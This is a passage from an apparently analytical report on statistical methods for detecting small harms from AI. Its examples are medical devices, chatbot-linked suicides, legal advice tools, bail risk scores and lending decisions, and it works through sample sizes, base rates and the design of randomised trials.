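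The paper also covers a problem that drug regulators do not have, which is that many medical products will run on a general-purpose model that another company may update at any time. According to Covington, the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such updates and respond to them. Frequent changes also make harm harder to study. *Validation is not enough*, a study of AI systems in routine clinical use, excluded systems whose developers often retrained them or changed their alarm thresholds, because the effects of deliberate changes would have been impossible to tell apart from decay in performance.

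ECRI, a US non-profit, has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026. He was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a device off, and questioned how much protection human review offers when a clinician only glances at an X-ray.

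ECRI's project has the best chance of the three of detecting subtle harm, because it aims to follow devices across many hospitals over time. Its success will depend on choices ECRI has not announced, above all whether to collect patient outcomes and include a comparison group. The design matters as much as the number of patients. Suppose 20 hospitals join and only ten use an AI adviser. If the correlation between outcomes at the same hospital is 0.01, each group of ten provides no more information than 1,000 independent patients, however many people the hospitals treat. The comparison could reliably detect a rise in the death rate from 10% to 14%, but not to 10.5%. If all 20 hospitals instead used the AI for a random half of their patients, about 5,800 patients per hospital would be enough to detect the smaller rise.

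## How would one tell whether chatbots raise the number of suicides?

A hospital knows which patients its AI advised and usually learns whether they died. A chatbot company knows who uses its product but rarely learns when a user dies, and the officials who record the death may not know that the person used a chatbot. The simplest method for dealing with these missing links comes from vaccine safety and requires only a count of deaths and a base rate.

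### Observed and expected deaths

Observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of people who fall ill after a vaccination with the number who would have fallen ill anyway:

expected cases = people vaccinated × yearly base rate × length of the risk period in years

Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and doctors report any cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, over the next 28 days. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, used the same period for most illnesses. If the disorder normally affects 1.5 people per 100,000 a year, one would expect 10,000,000 × 0.000015 × 28/365, or about 11.5 cases. If doctors report 30, the ratio of reported to expected cases is 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 3.7. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, a German study, treats such a result as a signal that calls for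 further study, because the whole interval is above 1.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. The worldwide suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At 9 per 100,000, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide each year if chatbots had no effect. A 1% increase would add 1,080 deaths, while a total of this size typically varies by chance by only about 330 (√108,000). An analyst who knew exactly how many deaths to expect without the increase, and knew of every death that occurred, would have a 91% chance of detecting the increase within a year.

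But the expected number is far too uncertain for that. Using a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 instead of 9.0 lowers it by 1,200, which is more than the harm in question. Both rates are also for a population with a standard mix of ages, which ChatGPT's users don't have. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's people, and few of them die by suicide. Without them, the rate is about 12 per 100,000, and the expected number rises to about 145,000. Where users live matters as much as their age. UN News (2025) gives regional rates from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would put the expected number anywhere from 48,000 to 138,000.

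OpenAI could narrow this range by weighting the rates by its users' ages and countries. Adjusting for loneliness or depression, which may lead people to chatbots and also raise their risk of suicide, would be much harder. Suicide rates also change over time. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That is about 1.8% a year.

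Vaccine researchers have had similar trouble with base rates. *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* explains that organisations chose base rates by different criteria during the COVID-19 pandemic, which made results for different vaccines hard to compare. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with historical rates on outcomes that vaccines do not cause. In large databases, most versions of the analysis raised false alarms for 20 to 100% of these outcomes, and adjusting for age and sex reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In the same test, the method detected artificial harms, but these raised the risk by at least 50%, so detecting them is little evidence that the method could detect an increase of 1%.

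The observed number is also missing for chatbots. Vaccine makers usually take theirs from spontaneous reports, according to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*. Someone who reports an illness after a vaccination generally knows that the patient was vaccinated, but a family may not know that a relative confided in a chatbot.

### What lawsuits and case reports can establish

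By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits before one judge in San Francisco, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). Several allege that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm or suicide (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October over various alleged violations (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

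Unlike the deaths in the earlier examples, these cases have transcripts. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user or failed to direct them to help. That may be enough for a court to find the company negligent, and it is certainly enough for engineers to start fixing the fault, even without a comparison group.

A chat transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have confided in one of them, or she might have told no one.

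At the rate used above, about 2,100 ChatGPT users would die by suicide in an average week even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their troubles with it. Investigators would therefore find distressing transcripts whether or not ChatGPT raised the number of deaths, so collecting more cases does not show whether it did.

The published collections also depend on who comes forward. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group's website, four of which described a suicide. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome in press stories about psychiatric harm from chatbots. But the press is more likely to report a suicide than a conversation that made a user feel better.

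Hospital records avoid some of this selection. Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Such notes became more frequent over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, said that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among staff (Aarhus University, *New research*). He also thinks that far more cases went undetected. The records do not show how many of the 54,000 used chatbots without harm, or with benefit.

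*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines, to mental-health harms from AI. Such reports could reveal new kinds of dangerous replies, but they could not show whether suicides had become 1% more common, for the same reason that reports about a drug do not reveal a small rise in heart attacks.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

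OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

This measures distress among users, and many people would be suicidal without any chatbot. The World Health Organization, in *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, cites indications of more than 20 attempts for every suicide, which would mean over two million attempts a year among 1.2 billion people. If the 0.15% rose, chatbots might be making more people suicidal, or more suicidal people might be turning to them for help, which would be consistent with chatbots saving lives.

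The figure also depends on the software that detects these conversations. Suppose 0.1% of users discuss suicidal plans, and the software finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of the flags would be wrong. If a new version wrongly flagged 0.14% of everyone else, the total would rise to 0.22% even if users' conversations hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives and that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

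OpenAI also had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the earlier model. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time when they rated replies on mental health. A year later, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer users to help. Such tests are worth doing, but to estimate deaths from their results, one would have to know how much a better reply changes a user's risk.

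### Evidence for harm and for benefit

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These answers show how the teenagers understood the chatbots' replies, but not how the same teenagers would have fared without those replies.

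Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring an effect in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They studied the Reddit posts of 3,451 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, for the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. Compared with similar Reddit users, these people began to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison accounts for stable differences between the groups, but not for events such as a bereavement or break-up that could lead someone both to try Replika and to write about despair. The study also measured only what people wrote, and most people who write about suicide do not die by it.

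*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, but only 37% of participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for dropouts statistically, which works only if their model of who dropped out is right.

There is also evidence that chatbots help. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika said without being asked that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Some of the 30 might have recovered anyway, and a survey cannot include users who have died. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate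 effect. The estimate for generative chatbots, which include ChatGPT, was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Randomised trials of chatbots are far too small to measure an effect on suicides. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults between an AI therapy program, ChatGPT and no treatment. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, one would expect one suicide every 60 years in a group of that size.

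Chatbots may well prevent some suicides and cause others. If they prevented 5,000 deaths among ChatGPT's users and caused 6,000, the total would rise by less than 1%.

### The antidepressant warning

Antidepressants posed the same problem, because doctors give them to people who already have a high risk of suicide. When a patient taking an antidepressant dies by suicide, the depression is always a plausible cause.

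The first strong evidence that antidepressants can raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people came in 2004, when the FDA pooled 24 randomised trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. An average trial, with about 180 participants, would have had roughly four such cases on the drug and two on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pooled trials had about 2,200 people per group, and the sample size formula requires only about 1,140 per group to detect a difference of this size. The FDA responded with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

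None of the participants died by suicide, so the trials could not show whether the drugs raised the number of deaths. Dawson and Pies (2026) argue in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence suggests the drugs protect adults and do not increase suicides among younger people. That is compatible with the FDA's finding, because a drug could cause suicidal thoughts in some patients and relieve depression in others.

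Researchers also dispute whether the warnings did harm. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) examined records from 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend, and a proxy for suicide attempts was 22% above its earlier trend. Suicides did not change. Critics replied that the proxy was a poor measure of attempts. The warnings also reached the whole country at once, so there was no unexposed group of young people to compare against.

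The argument continues. In October 2026, Britain's drug regulator announced new patient information for antidepressants (MHRA, 2026). It will include a card about the risk of suicidal behaviour, according to *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026).

A warning about chatbots could have a similar side effect if it drove away people who had no other support. A government could test for this by introducing the warning in some regions before others.

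Chatbot researchers could also copy the FDA's method by asking about suicidal thoughts in every trial, in the same words, and pooling the answers. Kuta and colleagues' trial had about 60 people per group. Nineteen trials of that size would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, if they recruited people at similar risk to the FDA's patients.

### Studies that could measure the effect on deaths

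Changes of model offer one opportunity to test for an effect. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and announced early in 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o in February. For about six months, paying users could therefore keep a model that other users had lost.

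Researchers could compare how suicide rates changed in the two groups. If 40 million people paid, about 1,800 of them would die by suicide in six months at the worldwide rate, so the comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 10% or more. The result would also be hard to interpret, because some users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. A rise in deaths after its removal could mean that the model had protected users or that losing it had harmed them.

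A planned experiment would be more informative. OpenAI could give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its users three months before the other half. One would expect about 13,500 suicides in each half during that time, enough to detect a difference of about 3.4%. The experiment would show whether the new model was more dangerous than the old one, but would miss any harm that both caused.

A trial would need fewer participants if it studied people at high risk. Suppose 1.8 million users who have shown signs of suicidal planning each have a 0.5% chance of dying by suicide within a year. If OpenAI randomly assigned each user to one of two ways its chatbot could respond, a year's data could reveal a 6% difference in deaths. Detecting the same difference in the general population would take about 50 million people per group. Such a trial would be ethical only if clinicians considered both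 responses acceptable and did not know which was better.

Researchers could do a self-controlled comparison, which needs no second group of people, by checking whether those who died by suicide had used chatbots more in their last weeks than earlier in the year. But people whose mental health is getting worse may turn to chatbots for that reason. Suppose people discussed personal troubles with a chatbot in 30% of their final weeks and 20% of earlier ones. The odds ratio would be (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or 1.7, which would suggest harm. If their searches for the same topics on an ordinary search engine had risen just as much, growing distress would be the more likely explanation.

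All these studies require someone to link users' accounts to death records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) urges companies to give researchers and health authorities anonymised data on harmful and borderline conversations. Such data would help explain how conversations go wrong, but without names, nobody can look up whether the users died. Privacy advocates want companies to keep even less data, and *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) argues that chatbots should store conversations only briefly by default because people disclose so much about their mental health in them.

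The random comparison of models would not require the conversations. OpenAI could send a national statistics office each user's name, date of birth and model version. The office could match these with its death records and return only the number of suicides among users of each version, so OpenAI would not learn who had died. Because users might still object to a government receiving a list of everyone who uses ChatGPT, the office would have to delete the list after the match.

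The matching would be incomplete, because many people sign up with little more than an email address. If the office could identify only 30% of the deaths in each group, the relative risk would still be correct, but the study would need more than three times as many users. Using a single country also limits what a study can detect. In a European country with 10 million users, about 1,000 of them would be expected to die by suicide each year, and a comparison of two random halves could reliably detect only a difference of about 18% or more. To detect smaller effects, several countries would have to run the same study and pool their counts.

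## Could these methods work for legal advice and court decisions?

Courts record who won each case, so legal outcomes are easier to count than deaths among chatbot users. But they are harder to interpret, because one side's loss is the other's gain and a loss may be the correct result. A judge can find an invented citation, the best-known failure of AI in law, in a single document without having to interpret case outcomes.

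### Invented citations

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases from around the world. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools.

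Part of the fall may only reflect delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the court's decision, the other 944 cases were decided before 2026. The database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

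The database also leaves out most errors. Charlotin generally counts a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material (*AI Hallucination Cases*). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools invented material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering.

Anyone can catch a citation to a court decision that doesn't exist, but other mistakes look like ordinary legal writing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have contested or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knew the client and the case would notice these mistakes.

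Software that checks every citation can make invented citations rarer without reducing these subtler errors, because it doesn't check the arguments. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases.

Subtle errors could also be far more numerous. US state courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Suppose people used AI advice in a tenth of those 15 million cases, and the advice made them lose one in every 100. They would lose an extra 15,000 cases a year, more than six times the number in Charlotin's database.

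### A two-point rise in a housing court

Suppose 70% of tenants in a housing court lose, and an AI adviser raises this to 72%. By the sample size formula, detecting the rise takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2016)/0.02² ≈ 8,100 cases in each group. About 5,670 tenants would lose without the adviser and 5,830 with it. The adviser would cause only 2 in 72 of the losses in its group, or 2.8%. The 70% is realistic, since 76% of eviction cases in a study of Maricopa County, Arizona, ended in a judgment for the landlord, according to Phoenix New Times (2024).

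A big court could supply enough cases. Stanford University researchers analysed about 150,000 eviction filings in Los Angeles. But a legal aid office handling 300 evictions a year would need 54 years to collect 16,200 cases, and inheritance or patent disputes are rarer and more varied than evictions.

Even in a large court, researchers usually don't know who used AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts, inferred AI use from the wording of their complaints. It estimates that 13.9% of the complaints written without a standard form show signs of AI drafting. This method can miss people who used AI only for research or translation.

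Such mistakes make harm harder to detect. Suppose 30% of tenants use the adviser, and a text detector flags half of them and 5% of everyone else. About 81% of the flagged tenants and 18% of the unflagged tenants would be users. The two-point difference would shrink to about 1.25 points, and detecting it would take roughly 2.5 times as many cases.

Tenants who look for advice also differ from those who don't. In Los Angeles in 2023, more than half of tenants facing eviction never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court can give when the tenant does not respond. Suppose 40% of tenants never respond and all of them lose, while half of the others lose, so that 70% lose overall. If only tenants who respond use the adviser, and it raises their loss rate from 50% to 52%, an analyst who compared that 52% with the court's 70% average would wrongly conclude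 that the adviser had prevented about a quarter of their losses.

It would be fairer to compare users with other tenants who responded. But if the adviser also persuaded some tenants with weak cases to respond, its users would lose more often for that reason alone.

Unfinished cases cause a similar problem. *The New Pro Se* could not determine whether win rates had changed, because many recent cases were still pending and cases that end early are not typical of the rest.

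Many disputes end in a private settlement, and the court learns only that the case is over. Suppose settlements average $3,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000, and the adviser persuades tenants to accept 5% less. Detecting the $150 difference would take 2 × 7.84 × (3,000/150)² ≈ 6,300 settlements per group, and researchers would need to know the amount of each. Legal privilege also protects most communications between lawyers and clients, so researchers may never see the advice that led to a settlement.

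### When is a lost case a harm?

A higher loss rate among tenants can mean that the court is making fewer mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tenants have a valid defence. Without the adviser, 150 of the 200 win, and so do 150 of the 800 who have no valid defence. The adviser is good at finding real defences but does not make bad arguments. With it, 170 of the 200 win, and so do 110 of the 800. Losses rise from 700 to 720, but wrong results fall from 200 to 140.

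A legal aid office for tenants might still object to this adviser because tenants lose more often. The office can reasonably use its win rate to measure harm. A court should care more about the number of wrong results, but counting them requires someone to decide the right result in each case.

If both sides use the same AI adviser, the win rate may not change. The adviser might improve both sides' arguments equally, or it might overlook a new tenant-protection law when advising either side, so that tenants who should now win keep losing at the old rate. Comparing the court's results before and after people began using the adviser would not distinguish these possibilities.

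### Deadlines, appeals and expert review

Missed deadlines show up within weeks and are nearly always bad for the person who misses them. If an adviser gave some tenants the wrong deadline and raised the share who failed to answer from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 cases per group would be enough to detect the increase. But counting missed deadlines would not detect an adviser that got every tenant to court on time with a poor argument.

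Reversals on appeal are much too rare to be useful for detecting subtle harm. Suppose 1% of losing tenants appeal and a fifth of them succeed. If the loss rate rose from 70% to 72%, reversals would rise from 1.40 to 1.44 per 1,000 cases, and detecting that increase would take about 14 million cases per group. Appeal courts also tend to ignore arguments that nobody raised at trial, so they would rarely correct a missed defence.

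Expert reviewers could find missed defences by reading the case files without knowing who used AI. Suppose they find a missed defence in 10% of files without the AI adviser and 15% of files with it, and 40% of the extra missed defences would have won the case. The loss rate then rises by two percentage points, as before. Detecting the rise in missed defences takes about 680 files per group, a twelfth of the number needed to detect the rise in losses.

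Reviewers can catch a missed defence because it is a fairly definite mistake. They would be worse at spotting settlements that were slightly too low, since each one might look reasonable. They also depend on what is in the file, so if a tenant never mentioned that the heating was broken, the reviewers would miss that defence too.

### Trials of risk scores for judges

The strongest evidence on algorithms in court comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people who have just been arrested. It uses a simple formula based on age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. A second formula turns the score into a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to leave jail.

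In Dane County, Wisconsin, officials deciding bail received the score in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that only the clerk who assigned the case numbers knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers.

The final results came in 2024, more than six years after the trial began. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of cases in the group with the score led to a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Griffin and colleagues conclude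 that the score "caused no harms".

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of its cases, which they put at around 40% of the total, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in arrest rates runs from about 1.5 percentage points lower to 3.5 points higher. Detecting a true rise from 27% to 28% would take about 31,000 cases per group.

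The true effect may be smaller still. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail decisions change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. In the cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the score increased agreement between decisions and its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. If 5.6% of decisions changed and 5% of those people behaved differently as a result, the rate of new arrests would change by about 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would take more than 300,000 cases per group.

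Ben-Michael and colleagues instead asked whether the score led to more mistaken decisions, such as requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can identify these mistakes individually, because the people involved were never released without bail. But random assignment means that the groups with and without the score should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble without bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 600 in the group without the score go free without bail and commit no new crime, compared with 580 in the group with it. The score has then led to 20 more unnecessary bail decisions.

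In the real data, the score did not significantly change the number of mistakes. Automatically following either the score or Llama 3, an open language model, would have led to more unnecessary bail than the human decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues had only interim data, so they present these results as an illustration of their method. Llama 3 is also well behind current models.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first analysis of the trial covered only one judge, and uses simulations to show how judges' exposure to a score can bias the results. For example, judges may apply the score's logic to cases where they don't see a score, as doctors may with holdout patients.

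A similar trial in Utah was about twice as large. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges released about 24% of people without cash bail when they had the score, and about 18% when they didn't. Rearrest rates calculated from the published tables were about 17.1% with the score and 16.2% without it, a gap that chance could easily explain.

For every 1,000 people, giving judges the score spared about 53 from cash bail or detention, while the effect on new arrests could be anything from 6 fewer to 23 more. Whether this counts as harm depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is compared with crime. Imai and colleagues calculate the results for many answers to that question, and find that the case for giving judges the score is generally stronger the worse one considers cash bail.

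### When courts assign judges at random

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which creates a natural experiment. Suppose a strict judge requires bail from 60% of people and a lenient one from 40%, and 33% of the strict judge's defendants lose their jobs, compared with 30% of the lenient judge's. The effect of bail on job loss is then:

(33% − 30%) / (60% − 40%) = 15 percentage points

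The estimate applies to people whose bail depends on which judge they get. It is valid only if the two judges affect people's jobs through bail alone. If the strict judge also imposes curfews, the 15 points include the effect of the curfews. In an earlier version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that use this kind of design to compare algorithms with human judges.

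Researchers could also compare judges who use an AI adviser with judges who don't. Assigning cases at random would make the two groups' cases similar, but the judges would still differ. Suppose the share of tenants who lose typically varies by five percentage points from judge to judge. With ten judges in each group, chance differences between judges would typically produce a gap of about 2.2 points between the groups, however many cases they decided. Detecting an effect of two points would take nearly 100 judges per group. As with hospitals, researchers would need fewer if they staggered the adviser's introduction and compared changes over time.

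### Trials of AI help for lawyers and tenants

Most trials of AI legal help have measured the quality of the legal work rather than what happened to clients. Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025) quotes the abstract of a trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, in which law students did six legal tasks using one of two AI tools or neither. Both tools significantly improved their work. Better work should help clients, but such a trial cannot show how often it changes the result of a case.

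These trials also tend to be small. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) divided 164 law students among three groups for an exam on spotting legal issues. With about 55 students per group, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which would be a large effect.

Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people paid AI tools for one or two months and gave a random subset extra support. Afterwards, 90% reported that they were more productive. Because everyone had the AI, the trial could test only the effect of the extra support, and self-reported productivity is weak evidence.

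Judges in Pakistan tested an assistant built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, most of the productivity gains disappeared without training. In about a fifth of requests, judges asked the AI to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning on its own. A slight bias in the AI's judgement could affect rulings through those requests, and counting finished cases would not reveal it.

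People without a lawyer often have no help other than AI. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026), Demetrios Karis of Bentley University compares withholding AI tools from them to withholding life-saving medicine because it might have side effects. But regulators normally require trials before a medicine goes on sale, so the comparison also supports testing the tools.

Testing legal help matters even when the help seems harmless. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes a website that let tenants look up their cases, investigate defences and fill in answers automatically. On average, it didn't change court attendance or case results. But Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive an order to leave their homes, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to have their cases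 dropped.

The researchers suggest that some tenants who would have paid or settled chose to fight, which provoked their landlords, but didn't fight well enough to win. An AI adviser could have the same effect. Still, subgroup findings like these can be false alarms, so another study should check them.

More evidence may come from Los Angeles, where about 92% of landlords in eviction cases had lawyers in 2023, compared with 14% of tenants. Stanford researchers are running a randomised trial there of clearer notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. They also plan to test AI tools, including one that helps court staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court issues them.

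Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a randomised trial in the same court and named their main outcomes in advance. They will count how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, have their cases dismissed, find a lawyer or receive an eviction order. An AI adviser could be tested on the same outcomes, but researchers would have to ask tenants how much they paid or received in a settlement, because none of these outcomes shows that.

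## Could these methods work for lending, insurance and investment?

A lender knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A health insurer knows how many requests it refused, but few patients appeal, so it rarely learns which refusals were wrong. An investment firm can measure its clients' returns exactly, but ordinary market movements can hide a harmful adviser for decades.

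### Applicants who never got a loan

Counting defaults among people who do get loans is much like counting deaths in a hospital. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures for LendingClub, a US online lender. Of the 53,367 loans it issued in 2012, 8,644 (16.2%) ended in default. Suppose a lender of that size let an AI set the terms of a random half of its loans, and the AI made defaults 5% more frequent. Detecting the rise would take about 66,000 loans in total, according to the sample size formula. The lender would need about 15 months to issue that many, and the loans would then take years to be repaid or default.

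LendingClub also rejected 337,277 applications that year, 86% of the total. The default rate among everyone who applied could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. The lender's decisions determine which outcomes it observes, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls the selective labels problem.

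The missing outcomes can make a harmful AI look like an improvement. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default:

| | Loan officers alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 (10%) | 54 (9%) |
| Refused | 300 | 400 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 170 | 254 |

The lender sees its default rate fall from 10% to 9%. To avoid 16 defaults, the AI turns away 84 more people who would have repaid (last row), but the lender never sees that number.

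Lenders often use approved applicants who look similar on paper to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. This goes wrong if loan officers approved people with low credit scores only when something else about them was reassuring, because the refused applicants with the same scores would then have defaulted more often. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites research by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumption that the two groups would behave alike holds only under narrow conditions. Sometimes a lender has no similar approved applicants to use. LendingClub gave no loans to people with credit scores below 660, who submitted 46% of its applications.

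*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) looks instead at how rejected mortgage applicants handled their other debts. They defaulted on these more often than approved applicants did. This is evidence about the people refused, but someone who falls behind on a credit card might still have paid a mortgage.

Approving some applicants at random is more reliable. In the example, suppose the AI refuses 100 people whom the loan officers would have approved, and approves nobody they would have refused. The lender could approve a random half of these disputed applicants, and would find that about 16% of those approved default. Estimating that figure to within three percentage points takes about 570 such loans, which requires about 11,400 applications. Roughly 90 of the 570 borrowers would default, which costs the lender money and damages the borrowers' credit records. Lenders therefore have good reason to limit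 such experiments to applicants close to the cut-off, but the results then provide little information about applicants far below it.

A lender can also learn from differences between its loan officers, much as researchers learn from strict and lenient judges. For example, a strict officer might approve 600 of 1,000 randomly assigned applicants, of whom 54 default, while a lenient officer approves 800 of another 1,000, of whom 96 default. The extra 200 approvals then account for 42 defaults, a rate of 21%. This assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would. Comparing two banks this way is riskier, because applicants choose where to apply.

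### Testing for unequal refusals

Fair-lending tests compare how often a lender refuses different groups, so they do not need repayment records. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants. Debt could explain the whole gap. The lender might refuse 5% of applicants with low debts and 25% of those with high debts, whatever their race. If 25% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants have high debts, the overall refusal rates will be 10% and 15%. The tests therefore compare applicants with similar debts, incomes and credit scores.

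Gaps often remain after adjustment for differences between applicants. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, cites evidence that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. A remaining gap can have an innocent explanation if lenders also consider something the data leave out, such as savings. Adjustment can also hide discrimination, for example if one group has lower credit scores because lenders overcharged it in the past.

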